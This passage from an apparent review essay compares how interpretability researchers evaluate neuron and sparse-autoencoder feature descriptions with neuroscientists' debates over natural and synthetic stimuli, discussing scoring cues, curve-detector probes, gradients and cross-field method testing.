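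A program that ignores the description can also score well on the mixture. In OpenAI's published test files, the strongly activating passages come first. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none in the others. Over 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. GPT-4 may not have used the order of the passages, but the rule shows that a similar score is possible without any description.

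Chen found a similar cue in stored fuzzing tests for 500 features. The active passages were usually cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked was right about 98 per cent of the time when active and inactive passages were weighted equally. The language models that had read the descriptions were right 84 per cent of the time. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code, and a less certain part of that reconstruction affects the size of the gap. The language models rarely shared the rule's few mistakes, so there is little sign that they relied on the cue.

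Chen also tested descriptions on ordinary text cut at random points, where neither cue was available. One commercial model scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions from other features. The descriptions therefore contain information about their features, and comparing these two scores is a better test than the raw score alone.

### Text written to test a description

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows why testing a description on a mixture of top and random passages can miss obvious errors. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the description correctly predicts that the neuron responds to them. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of five random passages does is about 0.05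 per cent, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score. If a tester instead writes equal numbers of sentences containing each year, the description is wrong for half of them.

Huang and colleagues applied this idea to 300 of Bills and colleagues' neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons responded to 64 per cent of these words and phrases. The researchers also searched a corpus for text that activated the neurons, and the descriptions covered only 50 per cent of it. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

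The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as a response, while the original scores mainly reflected strong activations. Even so, the results show that a score of 0.8 is poor evidence that a description covers everything a neuron responds to and nothing else. Among these 300 descriptions, higher original scores were not associated with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), but the original scores were close together, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

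Other researchers have made written text part of the score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a measure called clarity, which is high when text generated from a description activates the feature more than random text does. The measure comes from *FADE* (2025), which found that methods relying on a single score often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

### Recent tests of autoencoder features

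In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make the most direct recent comparison of real and constructed text. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages from a corpus and had it write ten similar ones. They then measured how many of the new passages activated the feature. The language model saw no description of the feature, so a vague description could not explain why a new passage failed to activate it. In an early trial, adding automated descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

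On average, 92 to 94 per cent of the new passages activated their feature in autoencoders with 65,000 features, and 85 to 87 per cent did in those with a million. But among 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages. People judged 79 per cent of a sample of passages that failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's exemplars, close to the 83 per cent for real activating passages.

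The averages are probably too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped responding when the corpus passages were shortened, which excluded 79 per cent of features in the largest autoencoders. The new passages also imitated the exemplars, so they were unlikely to reveal responses to very different text.

One known cause of these failures is feature absorption. Training encourages an autoencoder to use few features at a time, so a general feature for mathematics may stay inactive when a more specific feature for algebra is active. *DECODE* (2026) reports a case that looks similar, in which one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The exception became apparent only when someone compared the two features.

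A feature can also depend on a condition that isn't apparent from the corpus. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, an automated description will probably say that the feature responds to "Tom", and it will score perfectly on test passages from the same corpus. In an informal check, about half the descriptions were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers suggest adding synthetic text and better "hard negatives", which are passages that seem to fit the description but don't activate the feature.

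Broad descriptions can also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports a group of 101 features that share the description "plural nouns". The paper proposes testing whether a description can distinguish passages that activate its feature from passages that activate similar features.

Despite these problems, researchers still use scores on corpus text to compare autoencoders. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores depended more on how researchers ran the test than on the autoencoder's design. For simulation scores on one small language model, the random choice of example passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7 per cent. On three of the four measures tested, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the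 ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

The choice of corpus mattered even between two collections of general web text, so specialized features can't fully explain its effect. However, each sample contained only 320,000 tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would be active about 32 times in such a sample, compared with 1,000 times in Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens. Larger samples might give more stable scores, but they would not add contexts that the corpus lacks.

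## How far the two debates correspond

The search for an optimized image has a precedent in physiology. Nguyen and colleagues present it as a form of the neuroscientist's search for a cell's preferred stimulus, and Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, treat it as receptive field analysis for artificial units. Dataset exemplars correspond to natural scenes because they are photographs, with all the correlations of photographs, and optimized images correspond to gratings because both are artificial. But researchers in the two fields choose and use these images differently.

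A physiologist who works with natural scenes picks the photographs before recording and fits a model to the responses to all of them, including the many that leave the cell silent. An interpretability researcher picks exemplars by their activations and usually ignores the rest of the dataset. Nine exemplars are fewer than one in 100,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, and the rest matter even for interpreting those nine. If eight of the nine show sky, that is informative when one in ten photographs in the dataset shows sky, but not when eight in nine do. Spike-triggered methods compare the stimuli that preceded spikes with the whole ensemble, but a grid of exemplars includes no such comparison.

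Optimized images also differ from gratings because making them requires no hypothesis about the unit, although the constraints on the optimization assume something about images. A physiologist who superimposes two gratings, by contrast, is testing a hypothesis, such as cross-orientation inhibition. An optimized image may suggest that a unit detects dog fur, but researchers then have to test that idea on other images. In Rust and Movshon's account of discovery, stimuli chosen mainly because they evoke strong responses belong to the exploratory phase. Exemplars and optimized images both fit that description. Interpretability researchers are therefore arguing mostly about how to explore, whereas vision scientists argue mostly about how to model neurons they have already explored.

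Exploration is valuable because nobody can design a test for a feature they haven't thought of. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other, which the researchers would not have expected. A set of bars and gratings designed in advance would probably not have included that pattern.

### A probe set for curves

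The closest counterpart to gratings in interpretability is a set of synthetic images that vary in a few quantities the researcher sets. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used such a set alongside dataset examples and optimized images. They studied ten units in one layer of GoogLeNet that seemed to detect curves, each at a different orientation, and examined one of them most closely.

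The optimized images always showed curves, even when the researchers also optimized for variety. Cammarata and colleagues take this as evidence that curves cause the activation and that nothing else activates the units as strongly. But they note that a unit may behave differently below its maximum, so they also sampled photographs from the whole range of activations. The unit was active in 11 per cent of cases. Curves like the optimized one activated it most, and curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned activated it weakly. The researchers also recorded the weighted sum before negative values were set to zero, which showed how far an inactive unit was from its threshold. Straight lines tended to give sums near zero, and curves more than 45 degrees from the best orientation gave the most negative sums. This sample resembles a natural-scene experiment much more than a grid of nine exemplars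 does.

Many of the photographs with the highest activations showed clocks, so Cammarata and colleagues used the network's weights to check whether the unit detected clocks. Each unit in the previous layer contributes its activation times its weight to the weighted sum. Suppose a clock gives activations of 4 in a unit for arcs, 5 in a unit for numerals and 2 in a unit for straight lines, and the weights are 3, 0 and −1. The contributions are 12, 0 and −2, so the arc of the rim explains the activation and the numerals add nothing. The researchers turned the real contributions into pictures, which showed curves. A physiologist would have needed new stimuli to separate the effect of the rim from that of the numerals. Using the weights this way depends on knowing what the earlier units detect.

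Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The groups had clearly different activations. However, strong activations were so rare that they hardly showed up in a plot of how often each level occurred. The researchers therefore also weighted each activation by its size. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 for 90 photographs and 30 for another 10, the strong activations make up 10 per cent of the cases but 77 per cent of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total.

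Cammarata and colleagues suggest that labelling errors and noisy images explain the remainder, and they did find faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. They may be right, but a researcher who trusts the unit's response over the human label whenever the two conflict will find it hard to refute the hypothesis that the unit detects curves.

The synthetic images allowed a more controlled test. The researchers followed experiments on curve-selective neurons in animals and drew curves that varied in orientation and curvature. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. The unit might have been responding to any shape containing the right orientations, so they also drew angles, and then shapes that changed gradually from angles to curves. Peak activation rose as the shapes became rounder. This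 is the classical method that Rust and Movshon defend. Photographs would have been less suitable, because clear curves are rare in them and come without measurements of orientation or radius. The drawings also revealed a weakness in the units, whose activation could shift by several standard deviations after barely perceptible changes in a curve.

In the next layer, however, the researchers needed photographs to make sense of a unit. It seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded to curves at two other angles. The photographs it responded to showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers could measure the unit's tuning with flat curves alone, but those curves didn't suggest what the three angles had in common.

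*Curve Circuits* (2021) took the test further by building a replica. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to make artificial curve detectors, then compared these with the real ones on synthetic curves. The two sets had similar activations across a range of radii and orientations. Building a replica is a stricter test than writing a description because it requires specifying every weight. But agreement on synthetic curves does not guarantee agreement on photographs, which Rust and Movshon would use as the final benchmark.

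In their work on curves, Cammarata and colleagues argue that researchers are unlikely to miss anything big if every method gives the same answer. That is reasonable here because drawings, photographs and optimized images have different weaknesses.

### What full access changes

Barrett and colleagues list what a researcher can get from a network but not from a brain: every unit's activation for any stimulus, all the connection weights, the gradients, the learning procedure, and a record of every stimulus the network has received. Recordings from brains are sparse and noisy, and the neurons change over time.

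Chris Olah adds two practical advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers in different laboratories can study exactly the same unit, whereas a physiologist soon loses contact with a neuron. Researchers also have far fewer units to study, because a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of GoogLeNet, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1.

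The gradient may matter most for the choice of stimuli. In an earlier example, a neuron with the filter (1, 0) fired only when the filter's output was above 2, and four non-Gaussian stimuli gave a misleading spike-triggered average of (3, 1). If the neuron were a network unit whose activation rises with the filter's output above 2, a researcher could find the filter's direction by computing the gradient at the one stimulus that activates it, whatever the stimulus statistics. The gradient there points along (1, 0), because changing the first pixel changes the activation and changing the second does not. For a unit deep in a network, though, the gradient differs from image to image and describes the unit's behaviour only near the image where the researcher computed it.

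A digital twin also gives a physiologist gradients, but they are gradients of the twin's response, not the neuron's. Olah doubts that images optimized with a twin can establish causes as well as images optimized for a network's own units, because the twin's images may contain something that excites the twin but that the neuron does not need. Recording the neuron's response to the image only partly answers this doubt, because the neuron may respond strongly even if only part of the image matters to it. The physiologist has to show the neuron that part alone, as with the generator that could draw a bright spot only inside an eye.

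Artificial networks are difficult to explain even with complete measurements, which Barrett and colleagues regard as a warning to neuroscientists that better recording equipment will not be enough. Networks may also be harder to understand than brains in one way, since according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), there is evidence that they represent features in a denser and more tangled way. But the difference may be smaller than that suggests, because Klindt and colleagues found hints of the same tangling in recordings from the visual cortex.

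### Which arguments carry over

The published comparisons of the two fields discuss methods in general rather than the physiologists' arguments about natural stimuli. The verdicts in this table are inferences from experiments in both fields.

| Argument about stimuli for neurons | Does it apply to network units? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features of natural images occur together, which hides the cause of a response | Yes | Exemplars have the same correlations |
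| The statistics of natural images are poorly understood | Partly | Gradients replace statistical estimates of a filter, but descriptions still depend on the dataset |
| Neurons adapt to the stimulus ensemble | Mostly no | Weights usually stay fixed after training |
| Recording time is short | Mostly no | Computation is fast, but interpretation is slow |
| Responses are noisy | No | The same input gives the same activation |
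| Unusual stimuli can evoke unusual behaviour | Yes | Both optimized images and synthetic probes can lie far from the training data |

Rust and Movshon's complaint about correlated features applies to exemplars almost unchanged. Edge, bark and shadow appear together in the photograph of a branch, just as wolves and snow do in the wolf photographs. Olah adds that a unit that responds to dog heads might detect the whole head, an ear, an eye, the way the fur parts, or something associated with dogs that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to use optimization to generate hypotheses. Testing them is much easier in a network than in an animal, because a researcher can paint out the wolf and recompute the activation immediately.

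Physiologists worried that the structure of photographs would distort their estimate of a filter. Interpretability researchers can avoid that problem by computing a gradient, but when they describe a unit in words from its exemplars, the description still depends on what the dataset contains. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that different sets of sentences suggested different meanings for the same neuron. Optimized images also depend on natural statistics when researchers build those statistics into the constraints, as in MACO.

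Adaptation gave physiologists one of their best reasons for using natural stimuli, because a neuron may filter images differently when an animal watches white noise than when it watches natural scenes. This reason does not apply to an image classifier with fixed weights, because its activation for a photograph does not depend on the images it processed earlier. If a unit in the classifier seems to respond to different features in two datasets, either the samples differ or the description of the unit is too simple. A language model's activations do depend on earlier text, but the researcher supplies all of that text and can repeat it exactly.

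Physiologists have far less recording time than interpretability researchers. Showing an animal all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs at two per second would take a week nonstop, and Hubel and Wiesel's longest recording from one cell lasted nine hours. In a network, one pass through the dataset finds the exemplars for every unit. Lad and colleagues suggest that physiologists may have underestimated how interpretable single neurons are because they typically tested each one with only hundreds or thousands of stimuli.

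Even a fast computer can test only a small fraction of possible natural images. Kersten's estimate implied about 10^27 natural patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 30 billion years. Researchers' time is also limited, and studying ten curve detectors took months.

A network unit's activation has no noise, so there is no noise ceiling, and any error in predicting the activation comes from the description. The lack of noise also removes one practical reason for preferring optimized images. Wang and Ponce found them useful for fitting models partly because strong responses stand out from a neuron's random variation. In a network, a researcher can measure an activation of 0.1 as exactly as an activation of 10, so a clean measurement doesn't require a strong activation. People's judgments of the images still vary, however, which is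 why Zimmermann and colleagues' automated scores could not match human accuracy perfectly.

Researchers in both fields worry that unusual inputs may evoke responses that natural ones do not. High-contrast gratings can expose nonlinearities in the retina that natural scenes hardly engage, and Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images activated a network's middle layers in ways that photographs did not. The same concern applies to Cammarata and colleagues' drawings, which produced activations 24 standard deviations above average. A unit's response to a curve on an empty background may not show how it responds to the rim of a cup on a crowded table, so it mattered that the results for drawings agreed with those for photographs.

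Interpretability researchers have a better way than neuroscientists to define which inputs are usual. Felsen and Dan's case rests partly on the idea that natural input shaped the visual system, but nobody has a complete record of what a cat or its ancestors saw. For a network, that record is the training set. If a network learned only from cartoons, cartoons would be its natural stimuli and photographs would be out of distribution. Outside researchers lose this advantage when a company does not release its training data.

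### Using networks to test the methods

Many techniques have appeared in both fields. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of linear probes, which detect a property of the input from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. They are essentially the same as a method neuroscientists use to analyse brain scans.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using this overlap to test which neuroscience methods work. A researcher would apply a method to a network, derive a hypothesis from the result and test it by experiment. Lindsay would give the lowest grade to a method that produced no interpretable result, higher grades to one that offered some intuition or suggested a specific experiment, and the top grade only if the experiment confirmed the hypothesis. Lindsay prefers trained networks to artificial data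 with a known answer, because researchers who know the answer may credit the method with an insight they already had. Lindsay and Bau (2023), in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, also argue that networks would provide a much-needed test of these methods.

The choice of stimuli would suit such a test well. Researchers could describe the same units from their responses to gratings, noise, photographs and optimized images, then check each description against the network's weights and the units' responses to new inputs. The results would not settle which stimuli to use for brains, because an ordinary network lacks adaptation and noise. Lindsay notes that researchers can add noise to a network, but that how they add it would probably affect the outcome.

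Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ask whether neuroscientists' methods would identify the right model of a brain if they had it. They report that scores based on similarity of activity have a limited ability to identify a network's general design. This supports Bowers and colleagues' warning that a model can predict responses without working the way the brain does.

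Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the most recent direct comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that every conclusion about a mechanism depends partly on how researchers measured it, and they cite feature visualization, whose striking results may have little to do with the network's computation. They also advise researchers to treat the choice of what to study, such as a single unit, a learned feature or a whole population, as a hypothesis. In both fields, researchers first focused on selective single cells or units and later found that much of the information was spread across many of them.

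The Transmitter's *Trading places* is more pessimistic about exchanging methods. It points out that a simplified account of a network can fit the data used to create it but fail on new kinds of data, as models of neurons fitted to one kind of stimulus have failed on another. It also argues that prediction cannot replace causal explanation.

The two fields also differ in what they want to explain. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) write in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that AI researchers ask how a network's parts contribute to its output, while neuroscientists need those parts to correspond to brain areas or to known features of brain processing. Optimized images can help with both aims, but a unit with a clear optimized image may still be uninterpretable to a neuroscientist if it has no counterpart in the brain.

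This difference was apparent at the 2026 meeting of Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, describes a talk in which Olah urged neuroscientists to study language models. Olah argued that these models are easier to study than brains, and that researchers who can't understand them probably can't understand brains either. The attendee largely agreed but thought the argument missed the point for an audience that wanted to understand animals. Lindsay sees more common ground and, according to The Transmitter, has proposed combining the disciplines into a single science of "neural systems understanding", from which neuroscience would benefit most.
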